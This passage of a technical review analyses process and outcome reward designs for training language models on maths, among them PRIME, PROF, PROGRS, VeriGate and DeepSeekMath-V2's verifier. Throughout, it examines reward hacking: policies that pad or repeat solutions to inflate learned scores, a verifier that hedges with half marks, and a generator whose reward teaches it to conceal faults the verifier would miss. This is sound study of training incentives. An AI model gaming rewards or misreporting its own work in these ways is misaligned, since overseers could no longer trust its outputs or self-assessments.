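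PRIME needed 40% as many training steps as RLOO with the answer reward to reach the same reward on the training problems. Cui and colleagues report this as a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. The 6.9% improvement they highlight is also in training reward, not test accuracy. Updating the reward model made each step 28% longer (680 seconds against 531), so PRIME reached the same reward in about half the time.

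They repeated the comparison with three other algorithms. The table gives average accuracy on their five mathematical benchmarks after 240 steps.

| Algorithm | Answer reward | Answer reward and PRIME | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | 42.4 | 45.7 | +3.3 |
| PPO | 39.4 | 43.8 | +4.4 |
| GRPO | 40.4 | 42.4 | +2.0 |
| REINFORCE | 39.9 | 41.8 | +1.9 |

All four improve, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The paper's summary is more favourable, with averages over seven benchmarks (two of them in programming) of 41.0% for PRIME with RLOO and 36.9% for the answer reward. But the seven answer-only scores in the table average 38.1%, which reduces the lead from 4.1 points to 2.9.

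With 16 attempts per problem, PRIME led the answer-only run by 5.4 points on a set of AMC contest problems and by 1.9 on AIME 2024. It also stayed ahead with more compute, by 3.7% in a run of 800 steps and by 4.4% with 16 rollouts per problem.

Two further tests compared PRIME's training efficiency with that of other methods. In the first, VinePPO took 13.9 hours to bring a 1.1-billion-parameter model to 18.4% on MATH-500, while PRIME reached 18.8% in 1.2 hours with the same number of steps. The second followed the settings of DeepScaleR, a published recipe for training a small model distilled from R1. PRIME matched the training accuracy of DeepScaleR's first stage in about a third of the steps and about three quarters of the GPU hours. On AIME 2024, the only benchmark with a published score for that stage, PRIME was slightly behind, at 32.1% against 33.9%.

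### What the token rewards add up to

Like progress rewards, PRIME's token rewards telescope. From token *t* to the end they sum to

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} r_\phi(y_s)=r_\phi(y)-q_{t-1}$$

Here too, the second term is only a baseline. Setting aside the group baseline *b*, PRIME therefore trains the policy, on average, to increase the answer reward plus the reward model's score for the whole solution, which amounts to adding an ORM to the answer check. The token rewards can make the updates less noisy, but they don't give the policy a separate incentive to take good steps.

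Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but that guarantee doesn't apply to PRIME, although Cui and colleagues describe it as shaping of this kind. The potential at the end of a solution is *r*<sub>φ</sub>(*y*), a learned score, so the policy can still increase its reward by writing solutions that the reward model overrates.

One of their ablations isolates this score. They used the same reward model either to supply rewards or to replace PPO's value model, where it provides only the baseline:

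$$A_t^{\text{value}}=r_{\text{answer}}-q_{t-1},\qquad A_t^{\text{reward}}=r_{\text{answer}}+r_\phi(y)-q_{t-1}$$

Using PRIME's model as a reward differs from using it as a value estimate only by the score for the whole solution. On the five mathematical benchmarks, plain REINFORCE averaged 39.9%, an ordinary value model 39.4%, PRIME's model as a value estimate 40.8%, and the same model as a reward 41.8%. Without AIME, where the value estimate did better by three problems out of 30, the last two averaged 46.9% and 50.6%. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as rewards than as value models, but the formulas suggest a narrower explanation, that the gain comes from the learned outcome score.

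This is puzzling, since Gao and colleagues found that adding an ORM to an answer check changed almost nothing. They trained their ORM before reinforcement learning began, while PRIME trains its own on the policy's current solutions, which may explain the difference. A learned score might also favour correct solutions that resemble many other correct ones over those that reached the answer by luck. Cui and colleagues did not compare PRIME with an ordinary ORM retrained on the same schedule, which would have tested whether splitting the score across tokens matters.

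The program subtracts the baseline *b* once per token, which favours longer solutions when *b* is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. With *b* = −0.0005, an extra 1,000 tokens that leave the total score unchanged raise the first token's advantage by 0.5, half the difference between a right and a wrong answer. In PURE, a per-step baseline of the same form led a policy to write one-step solutions. PRIME's policy cannot merge tokens as PURE's policy merged steps, but it still has an incentive to change the length of its solutions.

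### Updated and frozen reward models

Cui and colleagues tested whether updating the reward model matters. They first trained a separate reward model on about 500,000 solutions by Llama and Qwen models, then used it in two runs, keeping it frozen in one and updating it in the other. At intervals, they paired right and wrong solutions from the policy and checked which the reward model scored higher.

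The frozen reward model started out accurate but got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated one improved, and the policy trained with it also did better on the training problems and the tests. A reward model that started as a copy of the policy, with no earlier training as a reward model, did better still. Cui and colleagues suspect it benefited from learning only from the policy's own solutions.

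Beyond this, a better reward model made little difference. Updating the reward model first and then rescoring the same solutions raised its accuracy, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same. A Qwen2.5-7B policy had test averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% when trained with reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

These results support part of the claim that online updating "fundamentally" mitigates reward hacking. If the policy starts using a phrase that the reward model overrates and its answers get worse, the next batch contains wrong solutions with that phrase, and the update lowers the phrase's score. This correction comes one round late, but the frozen PRMs in the PURE experiments had none.

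PRIME's reward model can learn to penalize only faults that make the answer wrong. If the answer checker accepts gibberish, the reward model learns to reward it and spreads that reward over its tokens. The repetitive solutions that preceded one collapse in PURE would also count as good examples, because their answers were correct. An independent PRM could still give such solutions low scores, whereas PRIME's reward model is trained to match the checker.

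PRIME also had a checked answer for every training problem, while the policies that learned to write almost nothing under PURE were trained with answers for at most a tenth of their problems. Cheng and colleagues object that implicit PRMs still depend heavily on known answers. PRIME cannot run without these answers because they are the reward model's only labels. Its stability therefore does not show that a learned reward would be safe on its own.

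### A flawed step in a right solution

The reward model is trained without step labels, so it has no direct evidence that a step is false when the solution's final answer is correct. PRIME would give the face-mask solution from Uesato and colleagues a label of 1, and would make its false claim about the length of a day more probable along with the rest of the solution.

The mathematics shows what even a perfect reward model of this kind would measure. Cui and colleagues describe the ideal as one that scores each right solution one point above each wrong solution to the same problem. With β = 0.05, a step's reward is then almost exactly

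$$0.05\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where *p* is the reference model's chance of finishing with the right answer. A mistake that cuts the chance from 50% to 1% costs 0.20. A false statement that leaves it at 50% costs nothing, and one that happens to raise it to 80%, perhaps by cancelling an earlier error, earns 0.02. This is a progress reward in the sense of Setlur and colleagues, measured as a ratio, with the reference model as the prover.

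A real reward model may judge steps better than its labels suggest, because it must generalise. If false claims about units usually lead to wrong answers, the model can learn to score them lower even in the occasional solution that reaches the right answer. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained agreed with human step labels more often than with its own answer labels. But that ORM judged solutions to school problems, and Cui and colleagues checked PRIME's model only on whole solutions, so their results don't show whether updating the model makes it better or worse at recognising false steps.

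Using these rewards to judge steps also requires choosing a threshold. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) evaluates an implicit PRM and other outcome-trained models on *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. It compares the change in score over each step with a threshold tuned for each model on the benchmark's school problems. Zero would be a natural threshold, but it would only separate steps that raised the expected score from steps that lowered it.

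### Comparison with answer-only training elsewhere

After 592 steps, the PRIME model averaged 48.9% on the five mathematical benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for Cheng and colleagues' answer-only run from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B base. The two averages use different AMC problems, since PRIME's AMC score of 57.8% is impossible on a set of 40 problems, the size of Cheng and colleagues' set. On MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, PRIME averages 53.3%, less than a percentage point above the answer-only run.

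This comparison can't settle whether PRIME's rewards help, because the training differed too much. PRIME's policy was fine-tuned on 230,000 solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning on about 150,000 problems, including some in programming. Cheng and colleagues trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH without the fine-tuning stage, and reported their best checkpoint. Still, their model trained with ordinary answer rewards came within a point of PRIME's score with far less data.

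Some of PRIME's 16-point rise may have only regained accuracy lost in the imitation stage. Its policy averaged 32.4% after that stage, while Cheng and colleagues measured 39.5% for the base model, though with their own AMC set. When Cui and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, PRIME learned much faster and overtook Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the base model within 32 steps, but it stopped improving after about 50. They suggest that its solutions had become too alike.

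*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to models that act over several turns. It describes PRIME as suitable only for tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, which is too strict, since PRIME's own programming reward is the share of tests a solution passes. The newer method trains its reward model on pairs of attempts, so it requires only a ranking of the two. It also uses the policy's previous version as the reference. Cui and colleagues had tried a similar moving reference in PRIME and found it performed about as well as the fixed one.

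## Counting step scores only when they agree with the answer

Like most of the mixed rewards described so far, PRIME adds its learned score to the answer reward, so a step score counts whether or not it agrees with the answer. In a group where every answer is wrong, the solution with the highest step score gets the highest reward, and GRPO makes it more likely. Several newer designs instead make the weight of a step score depend on whether the answer is correct.

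### Choosing which solutions to train on

One method uses the PRM's scores only to filter solutions and leaves them out of the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) sample more solutions than they need, discard those on which the PRM and the answer check disagree most, and train on the rest with an ordinary answer reward. They call this filter PROF.

In the main runs, the policy generates eight solutions to each problem and the program keeps four. The program averages the PRM's step scores for each solution, then keeps the correct solutions with the highest averages and the incorrect ones with the lowest, in equal numbers where possible.

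Suppose three solutions with right answers have average step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and five with wrong answers have averages of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The program keeps the right-answer solutions at 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong-answer ones at 0.3 and 0.2. It drops the right-answer solution at 0.5 because its reasoning may be faulty, and the wrong-answer solution at 0.7 because most of its steps may be sound.

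Ye and colleagues give an example of flawed reasoning that ends in a correct answer. The task is to find the fewest weighings that can identify a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model first weighs 3 grams against 8, which can reveal nothing, yet its final answer of two weighings is correct. An answer reward would reinforce every line of this solution, including the useless weighing.

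The filter leaves the policy less to exploit because a high PRM score can't get a wrong solution rewarded. At most, it gets the solution dropped from the update. Groups whose answers are all wrong or all right still give no training signal, however much their PRM scores differ. Another rule moves correct solutions with only one step, or with 30 or more, to the bottom of the ranking, which discourages the policy from merging or padding steps.

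Ye and colleagues trained three models on problems from NuminaMath, which contains about 860,000 problems, and used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM. They compared PROF with GRPO using only the answer reward, and with a blend that adds weighted PRM scores to the answer reward. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. In one version of PROF, the PRM ranks only the correct solutions, and the program discards incorrect ones at random.

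| Model | Before training | Answers only | Blend | PROF, right solutions only | PROF, both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The blend did worse than the answer reward on all three models. On the 7B model, its solutions grew longer and more repetitive, which raised their average step score. PROF's gain of more than four points, which Ye and colleagues emphasise, is measured against this blend. The better version of PROF gains between 1.8 and 3.0 points over the answer reward alone.

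PROF also generated twice as many solutions as the answer-only runs. But discarding solutions at random did only slightly better than plain GRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from the PRM's ranking. PROF still did better in a comparison at roughly equal compute, in which both methods sampled 16 solutions and PROF trained on only eight.

Selecting solutions by PRM score is itself a kind of reward, so Ye and colleagues go too far when they say that keeping the scores out of the gradient essentially avoids reward hacking. Correct solutions with high PRM scores get reinforced and other correct solutions don't, so the policy still drifts toward whatever the PRM scores highly. When the researchers sampled more solutions per problem while still keeping four, which gives the PRM more influence, accuracy first rose and then fell. Filtering wrong solutions also removes fluent ones from training,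 so the policy isn't penalized for them. That may be why this filtering hurt the Llama model, whose solutions probably differ from those that the Qwen-family PRM was trained on.

The evidence on reasoning quality is modest. A Claude model found flaws in only about 30% of the right-answer solutions that the filter discarded. A newer Claude model found flawed reasoning in 6% of the right-answer test solutions from the policy trained with PROF and 8% of those from the policy trained with GRPO.

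### Estimating where a solution goes wrong

Conditional reward modelling, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, builds the connection to the answer into the reward model. As described earlier, it rewards step *k* with log(1 − *h*<sub>k</sub>), where *h*<sub>k</sub> is the estimated chance that a solution sound until then goes wrong at that step. Going wrong here means reaching a point from which the solution can no longer arrive at the right answer. The chance that a solution of *K* steps ends correctly is then

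$$S_K=\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-h_k)$$

The table shows how this works for a solution whose third step is probably fatal.

| Step | *h* | Chance of still being sound | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.950 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.855 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.171 | −1.61 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.086 | −0.69 |

An ordinary PRM can keep awarding points after a fatal mistake, so a long, tidy ending may make up for the mistake. Here, no later step can raise the chance above 0.171.

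The researchers trained the model on *Math-Shepherd*'s labelled solutions. Training raises *S*<sub>K</sub> for right solutions. For wrong ones, it lowers *S*<sub>K</sub> and raises the probability that the first failure occurs at the labelled step. In the example, that probability is 0.855 × 0.80, or 0.68, for step 3. The step labels greatly improved accuracy. When the model chose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it got 56.6% right if trained with all the step labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none.

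Reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used 57,000 problems. The averages below cover six benchmarks, including two AIME sets of 30 problems each.

| Reward | All six benchmarks | Without AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | 49.5 |
| Answer only | 43.7 | 53.8 |
| Conditional model only | 48.5 | 56.2 |
| PRIME, with answers | 44.5 | 56.0 |
| PURE, with answers | 46.7 | 58.4 |
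| Conditional model, with answers | 49.7 | 59.5 |

Much of the conditional model's lead over the answer reward comes from AIME 2024, where the policy solved 13 problems. It solved only 10 when answer rewards were added, so the higher score was probably partly luck. On MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, the conditional model alone averages 52.4%, while Gadetsky and colleagues got 52.6% from the same starting model with only an answer reward. Combining conditional and answer rewards raises the average on those three benchmarks to 55.2%, which is better evidence that the step rewards add something.

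Training on an ordinary PRM raised the reward while accuracy fell and solutions became repetitive. The same happened with PQM, a reward model that learns to rank steps by their chance of leading to the right answer. In both cases, a repetition score rose to nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the conditional model, accuracy kept improving and expressions such as "let's check" became more frequent.

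The researchers attribute the difference to the link between steps and outcome, but the reward's ceiling of zero, which works like Clip, may account for much of it. Training with the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's score would help separate the two explanations. The link is also only a prediction, and the reward doesn't check the policy's actual answer unless the designer adds an answer reward.

### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

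Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do add PRM scores to the answer signal, but treat right and wrong solutions differently. Their method, PROGRS, gives solution *i* the advantage

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{answer}}+\lambda\tilde S_i,\qquad \tilde S_i=\begin{cases}S_i & \text{right answer}\\ S_i-\bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

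where *S*<sub>i</sub> is the solution's PRM score and the bar denotes the average over the group's wrong solutions. The score is an average over the steps, with a deduction when neighbouring steps get very different scores.

One example problem is to find the largest value of (*wx* + *xy* + *yz*)/(*w*² + *x*² + *y*² + *z*²) for positive numbers. The policy assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. The PRM still gave this well-organised solution a score of 0.736. The wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, so centring reduces the bonus to 0.093.

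Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. That would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution, right or wrong. Subtracting it only from wrong ones changes the average update, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

and this is zero only if a small change to the policy would not affect how often it is wrong. Centring therefore works as an extra penalty for wrong answers, here of 0.643λ. Their own comparison supports this reading. With four rollouts per problem, subtracting one average from the whole group gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while centring only the wrong solutions gave 74.1%.

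The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH, with DAPO and answer rewards alone as the baseline. With eight rollouts each, PROGRS averaged 35.6% over six benchmarks and the baseline 30.7%. Removing the centring lowered the PROGRS average to 32.2% and its MATH-500 score by seven points. On a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS had no average advantage, scoring 42.1% over the six benchmarks against 42.6% for the baseline. It led on MATH-500 by four points but trailed the better of two answer-only baselines by nine points on AMC23. Scoring every solution with a PRM also adds computation to training, which the comparisons of rollout counts leave out.

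PROGRS still uses the PRM's scores when every answer is wrong. The answer part of the advantage is then zero, and the 3/4 solution would become more likely because of its 0.093.

*PRPO* aligns the two signals by adding a solution's answer advantage to each of its step advantages. For a wrong rollout with an answer advantage of −0.375, the centred step scores from earlier (0.4, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.3) become 0.025, −0.075, −0.775 and −0.675. The faulty third step gets the lowest value, and a good step in a failed solution can still come out slightly positive.

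*PRL* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses no PRM. It takes the objective of maximizing answer rewards with a KL penalty and breaks it down into a signal for each step. This leaves no learned scorer for the policy to exploit. But since the objective is essentially the usual one, the step signals contain no independent information about whether a step is sound. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues collected published MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: 71.0% with PRL, 73.2% with PROF and 74.8% with PROGRS. The training setups differed too much for a fair ranking.

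### Plain weighted averages

In a plain weighted average, the step score counts equally whether the answer is right or wrong. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested several weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using GRPO and the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. Their reward was

$$R=\lambda\,\frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}}+(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{answer}}$$

A step counts as correct if its result matches a calculation in the reference solution. Solutions lose some reward if they have more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems, but they measured reasoning quality on only 45 of them and for only one of the three mixtures.

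| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy | Solutions with valid reasoning | Steps beyond the reference | Share of steps that match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 | 79% |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – | – |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy but the worst reasoning, with solutions that often contradicted themselves or repeated steps. Giving the answer a weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the number of valid solutions from 10 to 27 out of 45. That is a worthwhile exchange if the figures are reliable, but 45 problems is a small sample. Oddly, the policy trained only to match the reference steps matched them least.

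The result is weak evidence about PRMs, because this step reward compares the policy's work with a known solution. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so even the steps-only reward partly checks the answer. Most harder problems can be solved by several methods, so a valid step may not match any step in the reference solution.

Palandye and colleagues attribute the poor result at λ = 0.1 to conflict between the two signals. But they ran each setting only once, so a difference of 4.5 points could be ordinary variation between runs. The untrained model answered without showing its working, so some of the gain in every row may come simply from learning to write steps. A model of this size fails nearly half of these school problems even after answer-only training, so it has more to gain from guidance on basic arithmetic than a larger model would. Palandye and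 colleagues present the findings as specific to this model and dataset.

*VeriGate* tested another constant mixture, adding a weighted answer reward to the PRM score of every step. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. One possible reason is that a correct solution receives the answer reward once per step, so the mixture rewards length as well as correctness.

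### The price of gating

Making step scores depend on the answer has a drawback on problems the policy never solves. Under PROF, a careful attempt at such a problem that goes wrong only in its last line earns no more than gibberish. Crediting such attempts was a main reason for using step rewards, and progress rewards do credit them.

These problems are common for small models. *VeriGate* measured the share of training problems on which a group of samples contained no right answer, before and after one pass of GRPO.

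| Policy | Problems | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DAPO's training set | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO's training set | 79.2% | 77.5% |

*VeriGate* therefore reverses the gate and uses PRM scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. The 1.5B model, trained this way on MATH, averaged 27.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. About 70% of that lead came from one small contest set. Dr. GRPO, an answer-only variant of GRPO, reached 26.6%. With the 7B model, the lead over GRPO was 1.6 points.

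Limiting when the step scores count clearly matters. When the product of the PRM's step scores replaced the answer reward on every problem, the 1.5B model averaged 10.0%, similar to the PRM-only collapses under PURE. Using the same product only for groups in which every answer was wrong gave 26.7%.

But the reversed gate relies on the PRM for hard problems, where its scores are least reliable. *VeriGate* found that PRM scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO's harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. In a further test, the researchers trained only on the 2,969 MATH problems that the 1.5B model still never solved after a pass of GRPO. Using PRM scores raised the benchmark average to 24.7%, compared with 14.9% for GRPO on the same problems, but the policy still got fewer than 2% of its answers right on those problems.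 Ordinary GRPO on all of MATH had done just as well on the benchmarks.

The signal that PROF gives up may therefore matter less than one would expect from the share of unsolved problems. When Ye and colleagues sorted their test problems by difficulty, PROF's advantage over GRPO at equal compute was especially large on the harder ones, including those the untrained model had never solved. A policy can evidently get better at such problems by learning from other problems that it sometimes solves. Prakash and Buvanesh also found this when they mixed easier graphs into training.

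## DeepSeekMath-V2: partial credit for proofs

PROF and the other designs that gate step scores treat a right answer as a sign that the solution deserves reward. This goes wrong when the answer rests on bad reasoning, and it can't work for proofs, which have no final answer to match. DeepSeek trained R1 without proofs, but ten months after R1's release, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) described a model from the same company that learned from proofs, with a second language model marking each one 0, 0.5 or 1.

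### Right answers that nothing supports

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and a plain answer reward. Four annotators then examined 131 solutions that had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which fell into six groups. The largest group, with 34 solutions, used an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Another 22 reached the right answer by coincidence, for example by cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

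In 21 cases the solution jumped to a correct result that no earlier step supported, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step. One problem asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then proposed *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1 without deriving them, checked the case *n* = 1 and correctly declared this the only solution.

They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers. When they made it answer with no working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. An answer reward reinforces a memorised answer as strongly as one the model worked out.

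The replacement reward scores the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric, a list of what a sound solution to that problem must establish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to apply them. The policy trained on these scores solved 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% for the policy trained on answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

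The AIME figure is less convincing than the fall in miracle steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the test solutions. Its verdicts agreed well with people's and didn't favour either policy, but small errors matter more when a problem counts as solved if just one of 1,024 solutions passes. If Gemini wrongly passed one unsound solution in a hundred, a problem with 300 unsound solutions that reach the right answer would have a 95% chance of counting as solved. The number of miracle steps doesn't depend on single verdicts in this way. The reward model also made mistakes, as 17.6% of the solutions to which it gave full marks had faulty reasoning.

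### Marking proofs 0, 0.5 or 1

DeepSeek's verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, lists the faults it finds and gives a mark. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1. A proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematical experts to mark a random sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

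$$R_{\text{verifier}}=R_{\text{format}}\times\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

where *s*′ is the verifier's mark and *s* the expert's. The format factor is 1 if the reply contains two set phrases and a boxed mark, and 0 otherwise. With the format right, the reward is as follows.

| Verifier's mark | Expert gave 0 | Expert gave 0.5 | Expert gave 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
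| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A verifier that always gives a score of 0.5 earns at least half the reward every time. That score is the best choice whenever neither 0 nor 1 has a probability above 50%. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the expert gave 0, a 45% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0.5. A score of 0.5 earns 0.55 on average, while 0 or 1 earns 0.50, so the verifier does best by giving the least likely of the three marks. Rewarding only exact matches would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise a score that is off by 0.5 as much as full marks for a worthless proof.

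Training should still move the verifier away from scoring every proof 0.5. If some of its rollouts correctly give a proof 0, they get a reward of 1 while rollouts that give it 0.5 get a reward of 0.5, so GRPO makes the correct score more likely. Hedging helps only on proofs that the verifier can't judge. This matters when the verifier's scores are used to reward another model, because a confusing proof may then get half marks whether or not it is sound.

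### Checking the checker

The formula compares only the marks, not the reasons for them. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a small case. A verifier that also gives 0.5 gets the full reward even if its stated reason is a sign error that isn't in the proof.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to grade the verifier's analyses of proofs. They trained it to reproduce the grades that experts had given to a set of these analyses. It gives 0 if every fault an analysis reports is imaginary, and 0.5 if only some are real. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this grade and trained the verifier further. On held-out proofs, the average grade of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Both averages come from the meta-verifier, whose grades the verifier had been trained to raise,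 so the rise is weaker evidence of improvement than expert grades would have been.

The extra factor lowers the reward for hedging on a flawless proof. A verifier that gives such a proof 0.5 must either report a nonexistent fault, which brings the whole reward to 0, or report none, in which case its mark doesn't fit its analysis and the reward is 0.25. On a worthless proof, hedging can still get a reward of 0.5. The verifier can report a genuine slip, overlook the fatal error and give a mark of 0.5 without the meta-verifier lowering the reward. The meta-verifier is instructed to judge only the faults that an analysis reports. An analysis that finds nothing wrong with an obviously false proof counts as reasonable, so the comparison with the expert's mark is the only penalty for missing a fault.

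A separate experiment gives some support to rewarding explanations. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on university mathematics proofs, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also depended on the explanation. Rewarding the explanation raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, and the share of valid proofs it accepted from 65.5% to 66.1%. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the larger gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. Unlike DeepSeek's, their second checker also compared each explanation with an expert's analysis, so it could detect faults the explanation had missed.

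Their tests of existing models are stronger evidence of the problem. On 888 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but its explanation agreed with the experts' for only 55.1%. A reward based only on verdicts would also have given full credit for the rejections whose explanations disagreed with the experts'.

### A reward for admitting failure

The generator, the model that writes the proofs, had a related weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They added a reward for accurate self-assessment. The generator writes a proof, then an analysis of the proof, then a mark *s*′ of its own. The verifier marks the proof *s*, and a meta-verification grade *m* measures whether the faults in the self-analysis are real. The reward is

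$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times\Big(0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m\Big)$$

The table assumes the right format and sound criticism, so *m* is 1.

| Proof's mark from the verifier | Generator gives itself 0 | Gives itself 0.5 | Gives itself 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A generator that scores a flawless proof 0 or 0.5 would have to invent faults, so in practice those two rewards in the bottom row would usually be 0.76.

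A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits that it is worthless and nothing if it claims full marks. An admittedly worthless proof still earns less than a half-mark proof, which gets at least 0.38 even if its self-assessment earns nothing. If the two weights still added up to 1 but the one for honesty were more than a third, an honest worthless proof could earn more than a dishonest half-mark one.

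GRPO can amplify these differences beyond their weights in the reward, as it can with the language term in R1's reward. Suppose all eight proofs of a hard theorem score 0, and the generator's self-assessments correctly say so for only two of them. The rewards are 0.24 twice and 0 six times, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two of the eight proofs had been correct under an answer reward. Half marks are amplified in a similar way. If one proof earns 0.5, the other seven earn 0 and every self-assessment is accurate, the half-mark proof has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a complete proof would have had in its place. Both parts of the reward therefore keep training going on problems that the generator never fully solves.

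But honesty is measured against the verifier's mark. If the verifier misses a fault and gives the proof 1, a generator that also gives itself 1 earns the full reward, while one that reports the fault and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88. The reward therefore trains the generator to predict what the verifier will find and discourages it from admitting faults the verifier would miss.

The self-mark doesn't reflect degrees of confidence either. Suppose a proof is either perfect or worthless, with a 60% chance of being perfect. Claiming 1 earns 0.60 on average, and claiming 0 earns 0.76 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.4, or about 0.55. The generator does best by claiming 1, even though 40% of such claims would be false.

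### Training the verifier on its own labels

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, so the verifier needs newly marked proofs to train on. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the marking. For each new proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses. When an analysis reports faults, several meta-verifications check whether they are real, and the majority result is used. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it receives 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced expert marking entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

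Repeating the analysis catches faults that the verifier finds only occasionally. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a fault, eight analyses will find it at least once 83% of the time. But if the verifier never finds a proof's fault, the proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the fault.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this kind of blind spot. The NVIDIA team built a proof system from three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model and audited it on 300 proofs, using a jury of three outside models to decide which were correct. During its search, the system accepted a proof only if two of the versions gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgments. This rule let through 1.1% of the incorrect proofs. But one accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its result.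 All three versions had given that proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments.

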